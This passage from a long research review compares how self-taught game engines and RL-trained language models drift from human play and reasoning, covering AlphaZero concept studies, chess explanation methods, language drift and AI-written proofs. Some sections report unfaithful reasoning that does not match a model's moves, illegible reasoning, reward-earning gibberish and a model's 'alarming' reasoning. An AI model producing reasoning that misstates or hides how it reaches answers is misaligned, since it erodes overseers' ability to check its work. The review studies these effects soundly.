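To decide where in AlphaZero's network to look for new concepts, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through it. They calculated the rank of each layer's activations, which is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. If three activations vary but the third is always the sum of the other two, the rank is 2.

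| Layer | Rank for human games | Rank for AlphaZero's games |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 |
| 19, the last layer of the network's main body | 7,857 | 8,269 |
| 23, in the policy output | 6,544 | 6,771 |

AlphaZero's games had a higher rank than human games in layers 19 and 23, although the positions themselves were no more varied by this measure. The researchers concentrated on those two layers and treated the extra directions as evidence of knowledge missing from human games, but the higher rank could also come from unfamiliar types of position rather than useful knowledge.

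They therefore tested each candidate separately. A standard technique called singular value decomposition finds the directions in which a set of activations varies and puts the most important first. The researchers took the first k directions from human games and found the combination of them closest to v, which we can call hₖ. They did the same with AlphaZero's games to get aₖ. The novelty score compares the two errors:

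novelty = ‖v − hₖ‖ − ‖v − aₖ‖

A positive score means the directions from AlphaZero's games describe the concept better. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every k tested.

For example, let v = (0, 0.6, 0.8). Suppose human games vary most in the first activation and next most in the second, while AlphaZero's vary most in the third and next most in the first. With k = 1, the human direction can't reproduce any of v, so the error is 1. AlphaZero's direction reproduces the 0.8 and leaves an error of 0.6, so the novelty score is 0.4. With k = 2, the human error falls to 0.8 and AlphaZero's stays at 0.6, so the score is 0.2 and the concept passes at both values of k.

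This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. Of every 1,000 original candidates, about 24 passed the teaching test and 17 or 18 passed both filters.

The novelty test compares games, so an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use would count as new. The test may also be biased, because the candidate directions came from AlphaZero's games and might describe those games better even if the directions contained nothing unfamiliar. Applying the same test to familiar concepts extracted from the same games would show how large this bias is.

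### Four world champions

The four participants were all current or former world chess champions. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each test. Each puzzle was a prototype position, and the correct answer was AlphaZero's move.

The grandmasters first solved puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described a concept, or told the grandmasters which puzzles belonged together. Schut and colleagues count 36 to 48 puzzles per person, but this apparently includes the first set twice. Each grandmaster saw 24 to 31 different positions.

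| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle from the first phase, a grandmaster playing White put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, to g5, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then goes back to e3, so the only difference from the grandmaster's move is the pawn on h6. This small difference matters a few moves later, when AlphaZero's line gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White is better after the sacrifice because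 the pawn on h6 leaves the black king exposed, and would be losing if the pawn had not moved.

Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of White's own king. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the queen move "useful" but the pawn advance "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the teaching phase and two of four afterwards. Comments on other positions included "something new" and "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

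Provoking a weakness and sacrificing material are old ideas in chess. The researchers also found links between the concept and the already named ideas of gaining space and recapturing pieces. In this case, AlphaZero seems to have learned mostly when familiar ideas work, including in positions where people would not think to try them. This is less novel than a wholly alien concept would be, which may help explain why the grandmasters could follow the solutions.

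### How much the scores establish

The improvement is encouraging but statistically uncertain. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles, so the standard error can't be much below 0.3, and the gain is less than three standard errors above zero. Even this estimate assumes that results for different concepts taught to the same person are independent.

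The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and last phases at random. This avoids systematic differences in difficulty, but with four puzzles in each phase, one unusually easy puzzle changes a concept's score by 25 percentage points.

A more serious problem is that every participant received the teaching, so the grandmasters might have done better in the last phase simply because they had practised this type of puzzle. They had also just seen a dozen or more solutions in which the natural move was wrong, which could have taught them to look for less natural moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players this experienced would be less susceptible to it. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated concepts would help to test this. If that group improved as much, the grandmasters had probably learned to distrust their first impressions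 rather than learned the specific concepts.

It is hard to say what a grandmaster would learn from one of these concepts. The researchers admit that it is not immediately clear what the two puzzles described above have in common. Solving a new puzzle may also require calculation that the concept doesn't supply. A player could understand why luring the pawn to h6 is useful and still be unable to work out whether the queen sacrifice succeeds in the next position.

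Scoring by agreement with AlphaZero has the same weakness as move-matching, because a different move could be nearly as good. The grandmasters also had limited time, so the scores may understate what they could have learned. Their failure to solve 53% of the final puzzles is not good evidence that the ideas in them are beyond human understanding.

Grandmasters saw only concepts that a student network could learn, so the method would miss knowledge that is hard to pass on, along with anything AlphaZero doesn't store as a simple direction. The study therefore supports the claim that people can learn some of what AlphaZero discovered beyond human play, but it doesn't estimate how much.

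The rejection of 97.6% of the candidates also doesn't show that the same share of AlphaZero's new knowledge is unteachable, because many of them may have been familiar ideas or accidents of a single position. The 2025 article attributes the figure to the requirement that the student seldom agree with the finished network, and it doesn't report how many candidates failed because a student tried and couldn't learn them. The filter also tested networks rather than people, and a person might understand an idea that a network can't learn from a few examples. The grandmasters didn't improve on five concepts that had passed the filter, which suggests that people can also fail to learn what a network can.

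Later papers sometimes leave out these qualifications. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), for instance, cites the study as having identified machine-specific concepts transferable to humans. Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and recommend a larger one.

### Putting engine ideas into words

More recent research has mostly tried to explain engine play in words instead of teaching unnamed concepts by example. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) quotes an interview in which Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion, said that people can still disagree with engines but "have lost the ability to explain why".

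In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) look for explanations without examining an engine's network. A language model proposes a feature of chess positions and writes a short program to detect it. The researchers' method, BinProp, keeps the feature if it appears more often in winning positions than in losing ones and doesn't largely duplicate an earlier one. A material lead, for example, appeared in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. To explain a particular move, BinProp selects features that tend to be present after the engine's choice but absent after a weaker move.

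Press and Golubev tested these explanations on three groups of positions the method had not seen: those after the good move, those after the weaker one, and those after the good move where a later mistake had lost the advantage. An explanation's score was its lowest accuracy on the three groups, so a feature that was always present would score zero. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1% when asked for explanations directly and 29.6% with BinProp, the best result of the eight models tested. It reached 31.4% in Go.

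Any club player would recognise many of the features, such as extra material or the bishop pair. Familiar ideas can therefore explain some of an engine's preferences, but the explanations' low scores mean that they still miss a lot. The engine's reasons may be hard to express, or the language models may be poor at finding them. In a separate test, 15 titled players preferred BinProp's explanations to the direct ones 59.9% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.5% to 70.9%. This is weak evidence of an improvement, and it doesn't show that the explanations helped anyone play better.

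*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) takes another approach with QUEEN, a model that chooses a move and then explains it. The paper argues that an explanation depends on the quality of the move, so a model has to play well to give useful explanations.

Cui and colleagues measured whether descriptions improve people's play. They gave 30 university students puzzles from a children's book of chess tactics. The students solved some without help, some with the book's explanation, and some with a language model's description of Stockfish's plan. The opponent's replies were chosen to expose gaps in the students' understanding, and Stockfish estimated the chance of winning from the final position.

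| Help given | Average chance of winning at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 43.7% |
| Language model's description | 51.3% |
| Book's explanation | 53.1% |
| Perfect play | 72.2% |

The language model's description closed about a quarter of the gap to perfect play, and the book's explanation closed about a third. But the students had the description in front of them while they played, so the experiment tested whether they could follow a plan rather than apply the idea to a new position. The puzzles also involved standard tactics, not ideas that only engines had found.

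Cui and colleagues ran further tests with language models in place of the students. OpenAI's o3 scored 62.2% without help, 61.1% when given the names of the relevant concepts, such as "fork", and 81.3% when given a description of the engine's plan. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, improved from 19.5% to 32.0% with the names and to 58.0% with the plan. If people respond similarly, Schut and colleagues were probably right to show the grandmasters full lines of play, even if they could have found good names for AlphaZero's concepts.

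## What the games suggest for language models trained with reinforcement learning

A language model first learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge amount of mostly human text. Developers then train it further, increasingly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training, the model writes reasoning and an answer to a problem, usually in mathematics or programming, and software checks the answer. Training then makes the text that led to correct answers more probable.

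The first AlphaGo, which imitated people before it learned from results, is therefore a closer parallel to language models than AlphaGo Zero is. The table lists the differences between language models and self-taught engines such as AlphaGo Zero, and how each should affect how far a model drifts from human behavior.

| | Self-taught engine | Language model | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | Human text | Less drift |
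| Tie to earlier behaviour | None | Sometimes a KL penalty toward the starting model | Less drift |
| What the reward checks | A result that depends on every move | The final answer | More drift in the reasoning |
| Source of the goal | The rules | The rules of mathematics or code, or a substitute that developers choose | More drift where the substitute is poor |
| Room for strong players to differ | Small | Small for answers, large for explanations | More drift in explanations |
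| Source of the problems | Its own games | Mostly people | Less drift |

The rise in agreement with human moves across Leela's checkpoints is also a poor guide to how reinforcement learning will change language models, because their starting points differ. Leela started as a random network, which matches people only by chance, so its agreement could do little but rise. A language model already writes much as people do when reinforcement learning begins, so most large changes will make its writing less like theirs.

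A KL penalty kept the Diplomacy agent Diplodocus close to human play, while an agent that started from human play but had no penalty drifted away from it. But developers of language models sometimes leave the penalty out, as in both 2026 experiments described below. The penalty also measures distance from the starting model, so how humanlike it keeps a language model depends on how humanlike earlier training made that starting model.

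The reward is probably the most important difference between the games and language models. In Go, a pointless move gives the opponent a free turn, and AlphaGo Zero's search provides a training target for every move. A language model often receives one reward for a whole page of text. It can include sentences that contribute nothing, or use a word in a private sense, and still earn full reward. But the model has to read its own reasoning. Because it learned to read from human text, ordinary language should be the most useful to it at first.

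### Whether a human start lasts

AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master, which was first trained on human games, by 89 games to 11. Silver and colleagues gave Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 and Master 4,858. The match can't show whether human games left Master with lasting habits, because Master also differed from Zero in using handcrafted inputs and rollouts, which judge a position by quickly playing it out to the end.

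AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, used the same inputs and rollouts as Master and also started from human games, yet Master's rating was 1,119 points higher. A better network and learning method evidently mattered much more than the differences between Master and Zero. Starting from human games certainly didn't limit Master to human strength.

Whether Master still played like people is a separate question, and Silver and colleagues don't report how often its moves matched those of human players. Results from the Diplomacy agents suggest that a model first trained on human games gradually stops playing like people unless later training maintains the resemblance.

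### The argument that human text is a trap

*General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) argues that text limits language models as human games limited AlphaGo. Most text gives the results of people's reasoning without the steps, and a model can often predict it from surface patterns without learning the reasoning. Han and colleagues think this leaves the model in a local minimum, a state that small changes can't improve even though a very different state would be better. They propose training models from scratch to reason, using reinforcement learning on simple artificial tasks, and introducing natural language later.

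Researchers tested the idea in Go on a 9×9 board. One agent learned only by reinforcement learning. Others first learned to imitate games by the top 100 players, then trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

| Opponent of the agent trained from scratch | Games the agent won |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 100% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a penalty of 0.5 | 92% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a penalty of 0.1 | 66% |

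The results show that the penalty reduces playing strength, but they don't separate its effect from that of the human start. Testing an agent with a human start and no penalty would separate the two. Han and colleagues accept that, with unlimited training, such an agent could reach the same play as one trained from scratch. They reply that language models need a penalty because, without one, the models may learn to write gibberish that still earns a reward. This reply is weaker when a program checks the answers. In both of the 2026 experiments below, models solved more problems after training without a penalty.

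Han and colleagues also trained a small language model to identify perpendicular vectors. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on new problems from 89% to 93%. When they trained it on answers without reasoning before reinforcement learning, its final accuracy on new problems was only 80%, although it solved every training problem. This is a good reason not to train a model that way. But every version had started from human text, so the experiment can't show that human text itself holds a model back.

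Another of their results suggests the opposite. They asked models to use an obscure programming language to write programs that print two-letter words. OpenAI's o1, which had gone through extensive reinforcement learning, succeeded 64% to 71% of the time, while no other model exceeded 13%. Reinforcement learning had apparently helped o1 do much better than models that relied more on text, though o1 almost never managed to sort a list in the same language.

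Events since then are a stronger objection. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that this may be mathematics' move 37. Starting from human text doesn't confine a model to problems that people can already solve.

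A model that learned to reason from scratch might still go further, but learning this way is harder than the games suggest. An untrained engine can learn from the results of random games, but random text almost never solves a problem. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the chance of producing a particular ten-token answer at random is about 1 in 10^46. Han and colleagues therefore want to begin with tasks that use far fewer symbols.

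### Self-play without an opponent

Language models can also set their own problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to propose programming problems and to solve them. Each problem involves a program, an input and an output. The model has to work out one of these from the other two or, when the program is missing, from several examples of inputs and outputs. A computer runs the code to check the answer.

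The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of attempts in which the same model solves the problem:

reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

The proposer receives a reward of 0.75 if the model succeeds in two of eight attempts, and 0.25 if it succeeds in six. The proposer therefore gains most from problems the model solves only occasionally. This reward keeps the problems difficult, just as AlphaZero's games stay difficult because its opponent improves along with it.

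This training raised the average mathematics score of a model with 7 billion parameters by 10.9 points, although the training problems were all about programs. A version already specialised in programming gained 15.2 points. It started 3.6 points behind the general model and finished 0.7 ahead, so what a model learned before self-play affected how much it gained.

Despite the name "Absolute Zero", the models started from human text, so the method is closer to continuing the first AlphaGo's training by self-play than to AlphaGo Zero. Training without human problems should allow more drift, but running the code provides an outside check. KataGo's self-play had no such check when both sides misjudged the same ring of stones. Running the code can still miss a blind spot if the proposer never sets a problem that would expose it.

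Zhao and colleagues noticed that their models often wrote step-by-step plans as comments in their code, much as programmers do. They also report that a model based on Llama, Meta's family of language models, occasionally wrote alarming reasoning, which they call an "uh-oh moment". These are isolated observations, and both behaviors could have come from the text the models were first trained on. The study did not measure whether the models became less human.

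### Better chess with worse explanations

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) follows the language model Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct through supervised training and reinforcement learning in chess. The model at first gave a legal move in only 8% of positions.

One version learned mainly to name an engine's best move immediately. Another learned mainly to write out the next four to six moves of best play, counting both sides, and to estimate how much they would change the engine's evaluation. Both versions then went through reinforcement learning, in which they wrote reasoning before each answer. The reward depended on the answer, and the training used no KL penalty.

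| Measure | Best moves, before | Best moves, after | Move sequences, before | Move sequences, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were legal moves | 55% | 98% | 52% | 93% |
| Average rank of legal moves (0 = worst, 1 = best) | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Moves mentioned in the reasoning that were legal | 48% | 83% | 48% | 88% |
| Quality of the reasoning (1 to 10) | 5.0 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

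"Before" and "after" mean before and after reinforcement learning. The quality score is the average of three ratings by another language model, one of which measures how well the answer fits the reasoning (faithfulness).

The version trained on best moves chose better moves, but its explanations often had little to do with those moves. In one example, it considered moving its king to f2 and making its rooks more active, then answered with b2 to b3, a move it had not mentioned. Its reasoning became more accurate about which moves were legal but less connected to its choice, so a single score for "better reasoning" would not show both changes.

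Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that this version had learned to choose moves without words and then wrote reasoning to fit a choice it had in effect already made. Training on sequences gave the other version practice in writing moves that led to a verdict. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by examining the networks' activations.

Training on sequences may not reliably fix the problem. In a smaller experiment, with a quarter as much supervised data and half as many problems for reinforcement learning, the sequence version's quality score fell from 4.7 to 3.1. The judge is also imperfect. Its faithfulness ratings correlated at 0.68 and 0.43 with those of two human experts, who were among the researchers.

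None of these measures shows whether the moves became more human. An engine supplied the best moves and the rankings, so a model could improve on them by learning moves that few people would play.

### Drift in written reasoning

Concern about unreadable reasoning grew after the Chinese company DeepSeek released the language model DeepSeek-R1-Zero in January 2025. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a model trained on text, without first training it on examples of worked reasoning. The "Zero" refers to the lack of these examples, not to starting from random weights.

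Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, describe a DeepSeek model whose reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. When DeepSeek penalised the switching, readability improved but performance fell. Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people also mix languages, so the switching is not clearly a departure from human language.

They define language drift as the average of D(P‖π) over many prompts. Here P is the distribution of human reasoning and answers, π is the model's distribution, and D is KL divergence. They prove three results:

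- Supervised training keeps drift below a fixed limit, because the model has to stay reasonably close to its training text.
- Reinforcement learning that rewards only the answer sets no limit, because a model can write anything before a correct answer.
- Any cap on drift lowers the highest average reward a model can reach.

The second result shows that drift is possible, but Sullivan and Koller say it doesn't show that drift will happen. They cite earlier research in which reinforcement learning tended to find solutions close to the starting model.

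The third result seems to imply that readable reasoning must cost performance, but this depends on how they define drift. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time. A model reasons exactly as people do when they reach each answer, but gives the wrong answer with probability ε. Its drift is

0.9 · ln(0.9 / (1 − ε)) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / ε)

Drift equals 0.14 if the model is wrong once in 100 attempts and 1.06 if it is wrong once in a million. It grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero, even though everything the model writes reads like the work of a person who got the answer right.

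The KL penalty that keeps engines close to human play takes the two distributions in the opposite order. If people are right 90% of the time, a model that is always right and otherwise writes like the people who succeed has a divergence of only ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11, by that measure. A cap above that level would not reduce the model's reward.

Sullivan and Koller argue that on problems people nearly always get wrong, a model that kept human reasoning would have to attach correct answers to incorrect reasoning. But their theorem doesn't rule out that the model could instead learn to write the rare correct human reasoning more often.

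Their experiment provides more practical evidence. They trained three small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each model had five separate runs of reinforcement learning and five of supervised training on worked solutions, for 30 runs in total. The reinforcement learning used DAPO, which has no KL penalty.

To measure legibility, they cut each piece of reasoning off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three other language models saw the partial reasoning without the question and tried to predict the answer the first model would give. Reasoning counted as more legible when these predictions were correct more often. The last two columns of the table give the area between the legibility curves for the two kinds of training. A negative number means reinforcement learning produced less legible reasoning.

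| Model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training | Legibility difference | Difference at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems. About two-thirds of its apparent gain during training came from learning to stop after its answer instead of continuing with another question. The table's starting accuracy therefore includes answers that were correct but followed by another question. Llama and Gemma had much more to learn. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when reinforcement learning has to discover new behaviour, which would make it most likely on the hardest problems. Three models are too few to be confident of this, because Qwen's original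 training also differed from that of the others.

For Llama and Gemma, separate runs of the same model also predicted each other's answers less well after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. Separate AlphaZero runs likewise settled on different replies to the Ruy Lopez. People play both of those replies, however, whereas a language model may come to use a word in a way that no one else understands.

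The legibility test measures human language only indirectly. The readers were small language models, and reasoning that leaves the main calculation to the end would score badly even in perfect English. The supervised models had an advantage because they learned from clear worked solutions. Testing each model before any training would show more directly whether reinforcement learning had moved it away from ordinary language.

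Larger models show stronger signs of drift. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 paper by Jose in which leading reasoning models sometimes wrote passages people can't understand. Removing those passages considerably reduced performance, so at least some of the text was useful to the models.

### Whether AI proofs read as human

Mathematicians' reactions to the AI proofs of 2026 are the closest parallel to expert commentary on AlphaGo. Mathematicians are similarly divided, partly because the same proof can contain familiar ideas, take an unexpected route and be badly written.

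In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be one unit apart. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) checks and simplifies the proof and traces its crucial ideas to existing research in number theory. One new step was to use an infinite sequence of ever larger number systems instead of the single one used in the classical construction.

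Alon and colleagues called part of the argument "unnecessarily subtle" and found a simpler way to prove it. They also quoted the model's private reasoning, including the remark "Number fields deserve a closer look." A mathematician could easily have written that, and Alon had already pointed out a similar connection. But we can't tell from a short quotation how human the rest of the reasoning was, and people had used an AI tool to improve the proof's presentation before the experts studied it.

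*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a second AI system, based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, later reached the same central approach over 15 rounds of work without internet access. This fits the idea that good solutions limit how much strong solvers can differ. However, both systems had presumably learned from much the same mathematical literature, and the researchers who ran the second one already knew that the conjecture was false.

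Experts also recognised the ideas in an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Alexander Dunn, whose techniques contributed to the proof, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Mathematicians had expected a proof to need new concepts.

Physics World describes another AI proof, in which a language model solved a 60-year-old Erdős problem in less than a page. People had always approached the problem through probability, but the model used a different approach. The mathematician Jared Lichtman compared the result to Erdős's idea of proofs so elegant that God would have written them. As with move 37, people had not found the idea but could appreciate it once they saw it.

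They can't yet do the same with the Riemann proof. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that two leading Lean organisations confirmed the proof, but that Alpöge published no readable explanation. He put its length at about 60,000 pages.

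*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede) goes further and argues that a real proof must be something people can share and understand. The theorem is correct either way, so the disagreement is about what to call a proof.

The length of the Riemann proof is also only weak evidence that AI reasons in an alien way, because Lean requires far more detail than mathematicians normally write. Alpöge said he expected most of the material to turn out to be unnecessary. A person could produce an unreadable proof by the same method. The AI proofs that people have understood look much more familiar.

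Mistakes may distinguish AI from people more clearly, because a model can sound like an expert and still make errors that no expert would. Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* reports that mathematicians at a 2025 meeting were amazed by how much OpenAI's o4-mini sounded like one of them. But Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* quotes Mohammed Abouzaid, who helps run First Proof, a test of AI on research mathematics, as saying of some AI errors, "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" KataGo's losses to the ring attack prompt much the same reaction.

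### Measuring the style of proofs

In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked language models to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements* using only definitions, basic assumptions and earlier propositions. To compare these proofs with human ones, they checked which items each proof cited against the citations in a standard English edition. They measured similarity by dividing the number of items cited by both proofs by the number cited by either. If each proof cites four items and they share two, the similarity is 2/6, or 0.33.

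Three runs of Claude Opus 4.6 had an average similarity of 0.68 with one another and 0.37 with the human proofs. About 40% of AI citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% of human citations. The models tended to build arguments from these basics where Euclid relied on earlier results.

Much of this difference arises because the models had to list everything they used, while the human text often leaves obvious assumptions unstated. The Opus proofs followed the same logical path as the human ones in about 68% of propositions and a different path in about 27%. Different paths were more common when the human proof was long. A comparison with one human text also doesn't measure how much two mathematicians would differ, and runs of the same model should resemble one another.

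Newer models moved in different directions. Claude Fable 5.1 departed from the human proof in 7% of propositions, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 35%. Both are more capable than Opus 4.6, so greater ability alone doesn't determine how closely a model follows human proofs.

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) measures how well formal proofs avoid repetition. A proof can save space by establishing a result once and reusing it. AI-written proofs achieved 31% of the compression available to them, while those in mathlib, a large library of human-written Lean proofs, achieved 73%. Among proofs that called no automated tools, the figures were 55% for AI and 86% for mathlib. Mathlib's contributors revise their proofs for other people to reuse, so part of the gap may reflect editing rather than the way people first find a proof.

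### What to measure at each checkpoint

These studies mostly compare finished models, while the engine studies followed one network through training. To repeat those measurements on a language model, researchers would need checkpoints from throughout its reinforcement learning. They would also need to test its answers, its written reasoning and its internal representations separately, because these can change independently. In the chess experiment, for example, the answers improved while the reasoning stopped matching them.

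Move-matching is the easiest measurement to repeat. Dionisopoulos and colleagues have released their main chess models from before and after reinforcement learning. Researchers could run both on the Lichess positions that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used for Leela and count how often each chose the human move. Intermediate checkpoints would show when any change happened. However, the models' supervised training used engine moves, so a model trained on human games would be a better starting point.

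In mathematics, researchers could show every checkpoint the same unfinished human proofs and record the probability it gives to the theorem the person used next. Scoring the choice of theorem instead of the wording would keep a change in writing style from looking like a change in method. The proofs should be newer than the model's training text so the model can't recall them. A second mathematician's choices would provide a human baseline, and several training runs would show how much the results depend on chance.

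Internal representations are the least explored of the three, since neither 2026 training experiment tested for human concepts in the models' activations. Maia-2 represented threats equally well whether it blundered or found the best move, so a language model could also keep human concepts while its answers and explanations changed. Researchers could test this by training new probes on the same inputs at each checkpoint, then altering the activations to see whether the model still relied on the concept.

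The order of learning would be harder to interpret for a language model than for AlphaZero, which had no knowledge from earlier training. A language model has already been trained on text about both school arithmetic and advanced mathematics when reinforcement learning begins, so the order in which its scores rise partly reflects which existing abilities are easiest to draw out.

Expert judgement would need better controls than it had with AlphaGo. Mathematicians could read proofs by people and by successive checkpoints of a model, all in the same format, without knowing who or what had written them. They could rate the ideas, the line of argument and the writing separately, so that clumsy writing would not make a familiar idea seem alien.
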